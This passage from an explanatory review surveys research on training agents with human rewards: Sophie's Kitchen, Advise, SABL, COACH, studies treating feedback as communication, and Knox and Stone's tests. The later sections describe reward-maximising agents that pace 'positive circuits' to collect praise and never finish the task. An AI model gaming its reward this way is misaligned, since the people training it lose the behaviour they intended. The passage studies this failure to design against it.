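The size of the gain is less surprising given how much the yellow square could narrow Sophie's choices. At the start, Sophie faces the shelf with empty hands and has seven options: picking up any of the five objects, or turning left or right. A square around the bowl leaves only picking up the bowl. In that state guidance amounts to an order, and it conveys far more than approval given afterwards. The trainer couldn't use it to make Sophie turn, however, because turning involves no object. The experiment shows that newcomers could use such a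 channel well after a sentence or two of explanation. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from separating guidance from reward, and how much from letting people choose many of Sophie's actions.

### Trainers learn too

Sophie's trainers gave more feedback as the session went on. Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to give less, because Cobot's users had soon lost interest in rewarding it. Over the whole session, the trainers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, whereas Cobot's users had responded to about 5 per cent of its actions. The ratio rose over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many people were giving about one reward per action or more. Some of this effort was wasted, because the program used only the latest reward if several arrived during one action.

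The researchers attribute this to the ideas the trainers had formed about how Sophie learned. Several said in interviews that they gave more rewards once they realised the rewards were helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate reaction. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with large improvements all at once. This fairly describes how Q-learning looks from outside. A reward changes the value of an action in one state, and the trainer can't see the effect until Sophie returns to that state, often after a disaster has sent it back to the beginning.

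Many trainers tried object rewards early on but had largely given them up by the last quarter of training, explaining that these "did not seem to be working". They had worked this out only from what Sophie did, and they were right, because the algorithm treated an object reward like any other reward.

Under different conditions, feedback to Sophie might have faded as it did with Cobot. Sophie's trainers had come to teach and were paid by results, while Cobot's users had come to LambdaMOO to see their friends. Sophie's trainers could also end the session as soon as they were satisfied, so the data include no long period in which they had nothing left to teach. The researchers reported the rise only for the first three quarters, so trainers may have given less feedback once Sophie could bake.

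Q-learning benefits most from rewards early in training, when the agent is still exploring almost at random. Trainers who wait for evidence that their feedback matters before giving more of it therefore hold back when it would help most. One remedy is to show them sooner how the agent is using their feedback.

### Showing the trainer what comes next

In the next version, Sophie looked at objects before acting. The program found all the actions with values close to the highest, and Sophie gazed at the object of each for one second. A trainer who saw Sophie look at the tray, then the bowl, then the flour could tell that several actions had similar values and that some help might be useful. The pauses became shorter as training progressed and one action's value rose above the others.

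Thomaz put the game on the web, where more than 75 people played it. She compared players who had only the guidance button with players who also saw Sophie's gaze, to see whether gaze would lead people to give guidance when Sophie was more uncertain, that is, had more equally good options. Her categories for low and high uncertainty both include cases with three options, so the figures here exclude those cases by subtraction. Without gaze, players gave 64 per cent of their guidance when Sophie had fewer than three options and 15 per cent when it had more than three. With gaze, the figures were 52 and 21 per cent. Guidance did shift towards the moments when Sophie was more uncertain, but about half of it still came when there was little to decide.

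The gaze may not explain the whole effect. Sophie looked at each object for a second, so it also waited longest when it had the most options, while without gaze the wait was always the same. People may have given more guidance because they had more time to click. A third version that waited just as long while staring straight ahead would have separated the two effects. The published comparison also covers only the timing of guidance, so it doesn't show whether Sophie learned faster.

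Thomaz found a larger benefit with Leonardo, a humanoid robot with more than 20 motors in its face. People taught it the names of three buttons and then asked it to switch them all on. For half the people, Leonardo looked where they pointed, shrugged when it was confused and glanced back at them between steps. For the rest, it gave such signals only in answer to a direct question. In sessions with two or more errors, people with the expressive robot finished in an average of 112 seconds, compared with 293 for the others. In sessions with at most one error, they were no faster, at 90 seconds against 82. The signals helped people catch a misunderstanding before it spoiled the next step. Each group had only nine people, and they taught by speech and pointing, so the result supports showing the trainer an agent's state but isn't direct evidence about reward.

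### Undoing a punished action

Suppose Sophie turns towards the oven while holding the eggs, and the trainer sees a mistake coming and drags the bar down. Ordinary Q-learning lowers the value of turning to the oven with eggs in hand, which will help next time. But Sophie is still at the oven with the eggs, and the value of putting them in hasn't changed. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an early report with the same title as the thesis, Thomaz and Breazeal argued that an agent should respond sooner to a well-meaning teacher.

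In the modified version, any reward below −0.25 made Sophie reverse the last action if it could, as well as lowering that action's value. It turned back, put down what it had picked up or picked up what it had put down. It couldn't reverse the use of one object on another, since there is no way to take the eggs out of the batter. Thomaz tested this with 97 players on the web:

| Average per agent | Ordinary Q-learning | With undo |
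|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Failures before the first cake | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Actions before the first cake | 209 | 165 |
| Total actions needed | 256 | 224 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 |

The difference in total actions could have been due to chance (p = 0.095), but the other differences were statistically significant. The main benefit was avoiding failure, which would matter more for a real robot that might damage itself.

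If a trainer praises an action, the agent can carry on, but if she punishes it, the agent usually needs to correct something now as well as avoid that action in the future. *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, describes negative feedback as being about both the past and the intended next action.

An agent can't tell from a low number how to correct its mistake. In another task, Leonardo did nearly the opposite of undoing. If it demonstrated what it had learned and the teacher said "not quite", it stayed where it was and waited for the teacher to talk it through the remaining steps. It then stored the completed sequence as a new example. This works when the agent has stopped too soon, but an agent that has taken a wrong step needs to undo it. Thomaz thought an agent would need both responses, but she had built only one into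 each of her two agents, so neither had to choose.

### Why do trainers praise so much?

In the first Sophie study, the average participant's rewards were 69.8 per cent positive. Thomaz and colleagues initially thought this was because Sophie's behaviour improved, but they found that most people were already giving more praise than blame in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, put the number at 16 of the 18 participants. They also reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on Mountain Car, and found that 45 had given more positive reward than negative.

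For these figures, Knox and Stone compared the number of positive and negative signals early in Sophie's training, but added up the signals' values over the whole session for TAMER. TAMER agents improve within a few games, so much of what their trainers saw may have deserved praise. The Sophie figure is therefore better evidence that people are generous to poor performers, though even an agent that performs poorly makes many moves that a patient teacher could count as progress.

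Knox and Stone call this tendency *reward positivity*. It can harm an agent that counts rewards far into the future, because the agent may collect more reward by prolonging the praise than by finishing the task. How to reduce it or design around it depends partly on why people do it.

Thomaz and colleagues' first suggestion was that people were encouraging Sophie. They may see it as a pupil who needs motivation, or feel bad about punishing it, and some participants said they believed it would learn better from positive feedback. Experiments in which nobody was teaching the machine offer some support. In *The carrot and the stick*, Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2008) asked people to name or count objects in pictures with a partner, supposedly a person, a computer or a robot. Participants could award extra points when the partner was right and deduct points when it was wrong. Nobody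 told them that the points would affect the partner's performance.

The first of the two studies had only 12 participants and found no significant overall differences between partners, although people seemed to praise the more lifelike robots more and punish them less. In the second, participants praised Sony's robotic dog AIBO more than a human partner and punished it just as much. The extra praise is easier to explain as kindness to something that resembles a pet than as a teaching strategy. But many participants doubted that they were playing with a robot. The study also only compared partners with each other, so it shows that appearance can increase praise, not that it accounts for most of the praise Sophie received.

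The researchers also suggested that people gave up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect. Sophie reacted no more visibly to praise, but a lack of reaction is more noticeable after punishment. If you praise Sophie for picking up the bowl, you expect it to continue with the recipe, which it might do. If you punish it for picking up the eggs, you expect it to put them down, but an ordinary Q-learning agent may carry them to the oven instead.

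The bias in the first quarter is only weak evidence against the explanation that people punished less because they believed the agent ignored punishment. Players without guidance in the later comparison took about 800 actions to teach the task, so a quarter of a session could last 200 actions, which is long enough for people to notice and become discouraged. The TAMER records are stronger evidence against this explanation. A TAMER agent responds to punishment almost at once, yet nearly all of its trainers also gave more positive than negative reward. So the belief that punishment is ignored can't easily explain the bias in general, although it may have added to it in Sophie's Kitchen.

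The interface may also have inflated the praise. Someone who wants Sophie to pick up the bowl has to suggest it by rewarding the bowl, so the suggestion is recorded as approval. This can't be the whole explanation either, because TAMER's trainers had two keys and no objects to click on, although they might still have pressed "good" to urge an agent on. The display can also change how people use a reward button. Knox and Stone mention a 2013 study by Li and colleagues in which showing trainers the agent's confidence or past performance changed how many rewards they gave.

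Thomaz's later experiments could have tested the last two explanations. If some of the praise was meant as suggestions, praise should have made up less of the feedback once people had a separate button for guidance. If people had stopped punishing Sophie because it ignored them, they should have punished it more once it started undoing its mistakes, as Thomaz and colleagues had hoped when they proposed the change. For both experiments, Thomaz reported how well Sophie learned but not how the balance of praise and punishment changed, although the game logged every reward. She and Breazeal had also announced a third signal, just for motivation, to find out whether people wanted to encourage Sophie separately from judging its actions. Players in the guidance and gaze experiments didn't have this signal, so Sophie still received any encouragement as reward for its last action.

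## Is human feedback a noisy reward or a different kind of message?

Sophie's program recorded every signal from its trainer as an amount of reward, whether the trainer meant it as a judgement, a hint or encouragement. From about 2013, several research groups argued that pressing the "good" key is better understood as sending a message about how the agent should behave, though they disagreed about what that message is.

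Suppose a trainer is teaching a virtual dog to reach its house as quickly as possible without walking on a flowerbed. The dog has always trampled the flowers, but this time it sets off along a path that avoids them and takes longer than necessary. The trainer presses "good". An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would record a reward of +1 and look for ways to get more. But the trainer might have meant that the step was correct, or only that it was better than usual, or that she cares about the flowers. What the dog should do next depends on which she meant, and on how it interprets the times when she presses nothing.

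### A label that is sometimes wrong

The simplest alternative to reward is to treat "good" and "bad" as labels from someone who usually knows the right action but sometimes makes mistakes. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced an algorithm called Advise based on this idea. The group included Charles Isbell, who had worked on Cobot, and Andrea Thomaz, who had worked on Sophie. Advise describes the trainer with one number, C, the probability that a signal is correct. C is 1 for a trainer who is never wrong and 0.5 for one whose signals are random.

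Suppose the trainer has approved of an action p times and disapproved of it q times in the same state. If the action is right, the probability of that record is Cᵖ(1 − C)^q. If it is wrong, the probability is (1 − C)ᵖC^q. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the action is right as

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ),

where Δ is approvals minus disapprovals. With C = 0.8, one approval gives 0.8, and two give 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With C = 0.55, two approvals give only 0.60. Because only the difference counts, ten approvals and eight disapprovals give the same result as two approvals alone.

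If the agent also learns from a programmed reward, Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities. Suppose Pac-Man's own experience gives "left" a 30 per cent chance of being the best move and "right" 70 per cent, and a trainer with C = 0.8 has approved of "left" twice. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 for left and 0.7 × 0.06 for right, which rescale to about 87 per cent for left. An unreliable trainer would hardly have changed the odds. In Knox and Stone's action biasing, by contrast, a designer has to set the trainer's influence by hand.

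Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. They scored performance on a scale where 0 is the agent's performance without a teacher and 1 is the best possible. When the teacher commented on every action and was always right, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while action biasing scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher commented on half the actions and was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise still led in Frogger, by 0.22 to 0.09, but trailed in Pac-Man, by 0.13 to 0.25. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, but action biasing had almost no effect because its settings suited the smaller game.

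The test favoured Advise because the simulated teacher made random, independent mistakes, as the formula assumes, and in the main comparison the researchers gave Advise the true value of C. People's mistakes are less random. A trainer who wrongly believes a move is good will probably approve of it every time, and with C = 0.8, five approvals are enough for the program to put the probability that the move is good at 99.9 per cent.

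Advise also assumed that each state has only one right action, so approving of the roundabout path would count as evidence against the shortest one. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, dropped this assumption and tested the method with 26 people. The participants watched recordings of the experimenters playing Pac-Man on two boards and pressed one key for correct actions and another for bad ones. A program then played 1,000 games using these judgements, assuming that C was 0.7.

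| Average score | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| Human teachers | 462 | 413 |

People did better than the simulated teacher, though Cederborg and colleagues had expected them to do worse. The simulated teacher was based on only one way to win and marked most departures from it as mistakes, while people could recognise other winning moves. Beating it was not a great achievement, so the improvement over having no teacher is better evidence that a program can use people's judgements as fallible labels. The experiment couldn't show whether people's standards change as a pupil improves, because the participants were judging a recording.

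### What a silent trainer means

Cederborg's participants said nothing about roughly 30 per cent of Pac-Man's actions. Advise ignores silence, as TAMER does, which is safe but discards information if the trainer's silence follows a pattern. A clicker trainer's silence means the dog hasn't yet done what she wants, whereas a driving instructor who says nothing is usually satisfied.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, designed a learner that works out what its trainer's silence means. They describe a trainer with three numbers. She misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ⁺ when she thinks the action was right, and with probability μ⁻ when she thinks it was wrong. The probability of silence is then

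(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a right action, and εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong one.

A trainer who relies on praise might have μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. She is then silent after 14 per cent of right actions and 86 per cent of wrong ones. If a dog has four possible moves and no idea which is right, each has a 25 per cent chance of being right. Her silence after a move lowers that move's chance to about 5 per cent. If she relied on punishment instead, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ swapped, the same silence would raise it to 67 per cent. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ were equal, it would stay at 25 per cent.

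The basic program, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), needs a designer to supply these numbers. A second program, I-SABL, infers them. After some explicit praise and punishment, I-SABL can make a good guess at the right move in a few situations. It then uses how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong moves there to interpret her silence elsewhere. Because each estimate improves the other, the program alternates between guessing the right moves and estimating how often the trainer is silent until its policy stops changing.

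The researchers tested these programs with people who trained a virtual dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. Rats came from 12 places around the edge of the screen, and the dog could run up, down, left or right. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, a longer article, also compare the habits of two groups of trainers:

| How trainers responded | Volunteers' sessions | Paid online workers' sessions |
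|---|---|---|
| To most right and most wrong actions | 93 | 151 |
| To most right actions only | 125 | 25 |
| To most wrong actions only | 6 | 1 |
| Rarely to either | 3 | 1 |

Many of the volunteers came from dog-training forums, where people favour teaching by reward, so they probably used praise alone more often than other trainers would. Most of the paid workers, who trained the same dog, used both praise and punishment. A program that assumes silence always means disapproval would therefore suit the volunteers much better than the paid workers.

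In one study, I-SABL learned the right response to all 12 positions in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for a version of SABL that ignored silence. Both programs interpreted explicit feedback the same way, so the difference is fairly direct evidence that the silences were informative, though only 26 people completed any training.

An earlier study with 71 people is more relevant to whether feedback is a number or a label. SABL, again ignoring silence, reached a fully correct policy in 53 per cent of sessions. Two simple learners averaged feedback as if it were reward. The one modelled on TAMER reached a fully correct policy in 17 per cent of sessions, and the one modelled on Cobot in 19 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because SABL counted only the last signal after each action, so a trainer who hit the wrong key could correct herself at once, while the other two programs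 added her signals together.

When people did respond, they were usually right. Loftin and colleagues estimated an error rate of 8.5 per cent for the volunteers and 3.4 per cent in one of the studies with paid workers. These trainers were more reliable than Griffith's moderate simulated teacher or Cederborg's setting of C assumed, but they had an easy task, since anyone can see whether a dog is running towards a rat.

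Cederborg's results on silence are harder to interpret. The program learned faster when it counted silence as approval, even when the teachers had been told that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. But counting silence as approval may have helped only because most of the recorded actions were reasonable, as Cederborg and colleagues acknowledged. The actions came from the experimenters, who had played much better than a random player would, and a program that marked every action as good did better than one that marked every action as bad.

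Misreading silence can be worse than ignoring it. Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers in a 15-by-15 grid, where a program had to identify which of 192 possible tasks the trainer was teaching. When the trainer relied on praise, I-SABL needed about 69 steps on average, and a version of SABL that ignored silence needed 153. A version designed for trainers who rely on punishment failed in most runs with the same trainer, because it treated silence after each mistake as approval.

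I-SABL assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same throughout a session, but some trainers changed theirs. In about 7 per cent of sessions in the first volunteer study, people switched from praise alone to both praise and punishment. One participant forgave early mistakes because the task was new to the dog, then punished later ones once it had "learned" the right response. Cobot's User M is harder to handle if M stopped praising roll calls out of contentment. A program that had learned to expect praise whenever M was pleased would interpret the silence as disapproval, at least until it updated its model of M's habits. It would do better if it accounted for why praise fades when things are going well.

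### Better than usual

A language teacher might praise a beginner for a clumsy sentence that would disappoint her in an advanced student. MacGlashan and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that people judge an agent in the same way, by comparing each action with what it normally does. Reinforcement learning already had a measure of this, called the *advantage*:

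A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the value of following the current policy from state s onward.

Suppose the trampling route is worth 2 to the dog's trainer, the roundabout path 6 and the shortest correct route 10. While the dog always tramples the flowers, V is 2 and taking the roundabout path has an advantage of +4. Once the dog always takes the roundabout path, V is 6 and the advantage of taking it falls to 0. Once the dog always takes the shortest correct route, V is 10 and going back to the roundabout path has an advantage of −4. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would first praise the roundabout path, then ignore it and finally punish it, even though her goal had never changed.

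This would also explain why users gave Cobot less feedback over time, but so would tiredness or boredom. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for a case in which some people would praise an action that others would punish.

The researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told the workers that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them an example of its behaviour. The bad dog cut across the green squares, the alright dog took a roundabout route, and the good dog took the shortest correct route. Each dog repeated this behaviour in the first two rounds. In the third, all three dogs took the roundabout route, and the researchers compared the feedback that workers gave for the first step of that route, on a scale from −50 to 50.

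| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the roundabout step | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | Zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Negative | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback on the same step depended on what the dog had done before. That is a problem for both Advise and TAMER, which assume that a trainer's opinion of an action in a given state doesn't depend on the learner's policy. But the results match advantage only roughly. The alright dog was behaving as usual, so its advantage score should have been near zero. People punished it instead, and gave it a slightly lower average score than the good dog, although that difference was not statistically significant. They may have expected the alright dog to improve by its third attempt, and so compared it with the progress they hoped for.

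MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), for trainers who give feedback of this kind. It adapts a standard design called *actor-critic*, in which one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. On average, the critic's estimate equals the advantage. If people's feedback does too, the program can remove the critic and use the trainer instead. Writing θ for the numbers that determine the policy, f for the feedback and α for the step size, the update is

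Δθ = αf ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Changing θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely. Dividing the gradient by the action's current probability, π(s, a), compensates for common actions getting feedback more often.

For example, suppose the dog chooses between two routes and takes the path with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50 per cent when θ = 0. For this policy, feedback of +1 with α = 1 raises θ by one minus the current probability. One press of "good" raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62 per cent, and a second press raises the probability to 71 per cent. Silence leaves θ unchanged, so the trainer can stop praising a behaviour without the dog losing it.

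If feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a policy that no small change would improve. But the trainer can't see the agent's policy. She has to estimate it by watching, so she may judge the agent against a mistaken idea of what it usually does.

The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds based on its camera image. One of them trained it using a Wii games controller with buttons worth +1, +4 and −1. It took less than two minutes to learn each of five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, such as approaching the ball from a distance and backing away when close. TAMER learned three of the five but failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler lessons.

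TAMER also tended to forget, and in one scenario the researchers constructed, praise made the robot stop what it was doing. They first trained it to stay still when it saw the ball by pressing "good" many times in quick succession, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer pressed "good" once, and the robot drove forward. The many earlier presses had led TAMER to predict a large reward for staying still. A single press was a smaller reward than it predicted, so it lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. In COACH, even faint praise for an action makes that action more likely.

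The robot trials are weaker evidence that human feedback expresses advantage than they may seem. The trainer knew how COACH worked and deliberately gave the kind of feedback it was designed for. In one of the tasks TAMER failed, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then pressed +4 to reward the whole trip. In COACH, the credit from a +4 press took nearly four minutes to halve, so it covered the entire lesson. TAMER gave credit only to actions from at most 0.8 seconds earlier, so it could not have learned from that press however it interpreted praise.

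*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to the game Minecraft, where the agent learned from raw screen images, much as Deep TAMER had extended TAMER to Bowling. Neither version of COACH handles a trainer who keeps praising a mediocre action out of kindness. COACH always treats her praise as a signal to do the action more often, so the dog becomes more and more likely to take the roundabout path.

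### Do people expect the dog to want the treats?

Parents may give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet. He might use it again because he wants more candy, or because he has understood that his parents want him to. Mark Ho, Michael Littman and their colleagues asked which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach with rewards. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported the first results, and *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) added experiments with programs that learned from the feedback.

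Their task used a grid of nine tiles. A dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach its house at the top right without stepping on the four garden tiles at the bottom right, so it should go up twice and then right twice. Praising each of these steps shows the dog the route clearly. But a dog that only wants praise can step back and earn more by stepping forward again. This is a *positive circuit*, a loop of behaviour that earns more praise than blame each time round. People who expected the dog to collect rewards should avoid creating such loops, or at least remove them when the dog starts to exploit them.

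In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers also asked them which combinations of rewards and punishments a dog would accept. Judging by their answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would gain from repeating. One loop, up the path and back through the garden, earned an average of +1.20 per round, even though it included punishments for trampling.

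Some of these people might have been using treats as incentives and praise as messages. Ho and colleagues therefore let one group use only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, and another only spoken praise and scolding. The results barely differed. Feedback from 36 of 40 people in the first group contained loops, compared with 35 of 40 in the second.

People might also have meant to reward each step only until the dog had learned it. To check this, the researchers had 41 people train a single dog whose scripted behaviour improved until it was perfect. After seven perfect days, the average return from the loop was +0.19, no longer clearly different from zero, but people still gave the steps along the path an average reward of about 0.43. So praise fades as a learner improves, as MacGlashan and colleagues would expect, but much more slowly than advantage, which is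 zero for a step that the dog takes every day.

In the last set of experiments, 540 people trained programs that really did learn from their feedback. The learner appeared as a dog, or as a four-year-old called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without dirtying a white carpet. Some programs tried to maximise reward. Others tried to work out which policy π* the trainer wanted, by computing

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

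Such a program starts with a probability for each policy the trainer might want. When she gives feedback, it multiplies each probability by the chance that she would give that feedback if she wanted that policy.

People were much more successful at teaching the whole task to these programs than to the reward maximisers. The reward maximisers also learned to stay on the path, but often kept collecting praise there instead of entering the house. Their trainers did not respond by giving less praise for steps along the path. In general, the better a program was at maximising reward, the worse people were at training it. A simulated teacher did manage to teach the reward maximisers the task, by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing steps into the garden or back along the path.

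There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding that people's rewards are messages. The first is that people can create a positive circuit by accident while trying to design an incentive. Randløv and Alstrøm's bonus for cycling towards a goal contained one, and they certainly intended their simulated cyclist to maximise the bonus. The second is that Ho's participants had only ten short rounds and didn't know what kind of learner they were training. They watched the dog walk back and forth and still didn't change their approach, which is stronger evidence for messages than the circuit alone, but some may have noticed the problem without working out how to fix it.

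The other reason is that only an agent that looks ahead has a reason to exploit a positive circuit. A myopic agent won't step back to earn praise later, so people who think of a dog as wanting its next treat might give exactly the feedback that Ho and colleagues observed. The experiments do show that people's rewards are badly suited to an agent that maximises long-term reward. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a myopic learner avoids positive circuits, but object that it can't use what it learns about one action to plan later ones.

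### Inferring what the trainer wants

If feedback is communication, the learner still has to work out what the trainer is commenting on. In the first experiment with single moves, Ho and colleagues grouped people by how they responded. Fifteen mostly praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 judged the tile where the dog ended up, praising any step onto the path, including steps away from the house, and punishing any step into the garden. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups.

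If Advise had learned from those 16 people, it would have treated walking backwards along the path as correct. Their feedback makes more sense if they meant that dogs may walk on the garden path but not among the flowers. Ho and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the complete route.

A program can pick up such a general rule only if it considers goals as well as single actions. One of Ho's programs started by giving equal probability to all 2,592 possible policies in the garden, so, like Advise, it could learn nothing from praise on one tile about what to do on the others. On Loftin's 15-by-15 grid, by contrast, I-SABL assumed that the trainer had one of 192 tasks in mind, each with its own goal and obstacles. With a simulated trainer who commented on most actions, it identified the task after about 39 signals, fewer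 than one for every five of the grid's 225 squares.

But the assumption has to match what people mean. Another of Ho's programs considered only policies that would make sense if each tile was good, bad or neutral in itself, which left 398 possibilities. This program should have learned faster, but people generally found it harder to teach than the one with no assumptions. Because they praised every step along the path, it first inferred that they liked the path tiles, when they cared about the house.

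The dog with the flowerbed would face the same risk. The table shows how each approach would interpret praise for the dog's first roundabout step, and how it would interpret the trainer's later behaviour.

| Approach | Praise for the roundabout step | Silence when the dog repeats it | Punishment for it after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible label | The step is probably right | No information | The trainer made a mistake, now or earlier |
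| Label plus the trainer's habits | The step is probably right, and she praises what she likes | If she usually praises right actions, the step is probably wrong | As above |
| Advantage | The step is better than trampling the flowers | It is now about average | The dog can do better |
| Evidence of a goal | She probably wants the flowers left alone | Depends on how she uses silence | She probably wants speed as well |

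A dog that inferred the right goal would learn the most from the first press of "good". It could avoid other flowerbeds it had never seen and look for a faster way around this one. If it inferred the wrong goal, it might decide that the trainer liked the roundabout path. The other approaches give the dog less information, but they also require less guessing about her intentions.

The four approaches are compatible in principle. A program could infer a goal while allowing for the trainer's mistakes, her use of silence and the standard she sets at each stage. The evidence suggests that people's feedback also mixes them. People judge a step partly by how the learner has behaved before, so their feedback isn't a fixed label, but they also keep praising steps the learner has mastered, which they wouldn't do if feedback were pure advantage. One reason for modelling the trainer was to reduce the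 feedback a program needs, but the more of these factors it tries to model, the more feedback it needs to work out what its trainer is like.

People interpret each other's feedback in similar ways. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020) found that people expect a harmless punishment that clearly communicates disapproval to work as well as a harmful one. Ho and colleagues also describe experiments by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others on how learners react to praise. When people thought a teacher didn't know how able they were, they took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one. When they thought the teacher did know, the pattern reversed, presumably because praise for an ordinary performance suggested that the teacher had expected less of them.

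## Why can an agent that maximises approval fail at the task?

Ho's reward-maximising dogs often paced the garden path for praise instead of entering the house, a kind of failure that Knox and Stone had predicted and tested for in 2012. Such a dog does well on its learning objective, the sum of future reward, and fails only at the trainer's task objective.

A designer can choose the discount factor γ and whether the agent treats the goal as the end of the task, but not what the trainer will reward. Across six experiments, Knox and Stone looked for the choices that make an agent that maximises human reward also do what its trainer wants.

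### A loop that pays better than the goal

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to reach some water 19 moves away and gives it +1 for every correct move. She also praises some moves that don't help it get there, which creates a "positive circuit", a loop near the start where the robot earns an average of 0.5 per move. The task ends when the robot reaches the water.

Treating every move on the loop as worth exactly 0.5, the two options have these values at the start:

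loop = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

path = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁸ = (1 − γ¹⁹) / (1 − γ)

| γ | Loop for ever | Path to the water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17 |
| 1 | No limit | 19 |

The trainer praises each correct move twice as much as each move on the loop, but the path ends after 19 moves and the loop never ends. When the discount factor γ is above about 0.96, the loop therefore earns more total discounted reward than the path, so an agent that maximises approval stays on the loop and never finishes the task.

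The incentive to keep collecting reward instead of finishing is stronger near the goal, where finishing earns little further reward. Suppose the robot is one move from the water, a step back earns nothing, and the step forward again earns +1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, repeating those two steps forever is worth 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 50. The trainer would have to reward the robot's arrival with at least that much, or fifty presses of a key worth +1. At γ = 0.7 she would need only 1.4, but at γ = 1 no finite reward is large enough.

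She could also remove the incentive to loop by punishing each step back as strongly as she praises each step forward. Ng, Harada and Russell's safe bonuses have this property when γ is 1. But the trainer would have to get the balance right on every loop the robot might find, and nearly all trainers in the earlier experiments praised more than they punished. Knox and Stone thought giving reward without creating any positive circuits might be "severely unnatural" for people.

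### Nineteen reward models on Mountain Car

In their first test, Knox and Stone reused the records of the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on this task. They built a fixed reward model from each person's record, then trained a new agent on that model's predictions as if they were a programmed reward. The agent was a version of Sarsa that could search up to three steps ahead. It practised for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors between 0 and 1, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top of the hill.

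At γ = 1, all 19 reward models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never got out during the last 500 episodes. The same happened with 18 of the 19 at γ = 0.99. The agents at γ = 1 had driven well early on. This lasted for varying lengths of time before their performance quickly collapsed, so further practice at the learning objective made them fail at the task.

Predicted human reward moved in the opposite direction from task performance. With all 19 models, the agent collected more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. With 16 of them, every discount factor that produced the worst possible driving also produced more reward than any that led to better driving, and the other three broke this pattern only by small margins. Some of the rise occurs because an agent that never finishes has all 400 steps in which to collect praise, which is also what makes driving in a loop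 attractive. Knox and Stone also watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

These trainers had been teaching a myopic agent and may have adapted their rewards to it. If the agent had exploited their praise, they might have praised it less freely. The Mountain Car test couldn't show this because the trainers were no longer there to change their feedback.

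### Training an agent that looks ahead

For the next experiment, Knox and Stone needed an agent that could plan far ahead while a person was still training it. They later named it VI-TAMER, after *value iteration*, a standard method for calculating values when the program already knows where each action leads. VI-TAMER learns a reward model Ĥ from the trainer, as TAMER does. Meanwhile it keeps recalculating the value of every square with the update

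V(s) ← the largest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) over all actions a,

where s′ is the square that action a leads to. The robot then takes the action with the highest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′). If γ is 0, the second term disappears and it chooses as a TAMER agent would.

The grid had only 30 squares, and the program went through all of them about 40 times per move, so it could adjust to a change in the trainer's rewards within a few moves. This speed mattered to the experiment because if such an agent fails, the fault probably lies in its learning objective and not in how well it pursues that objective.

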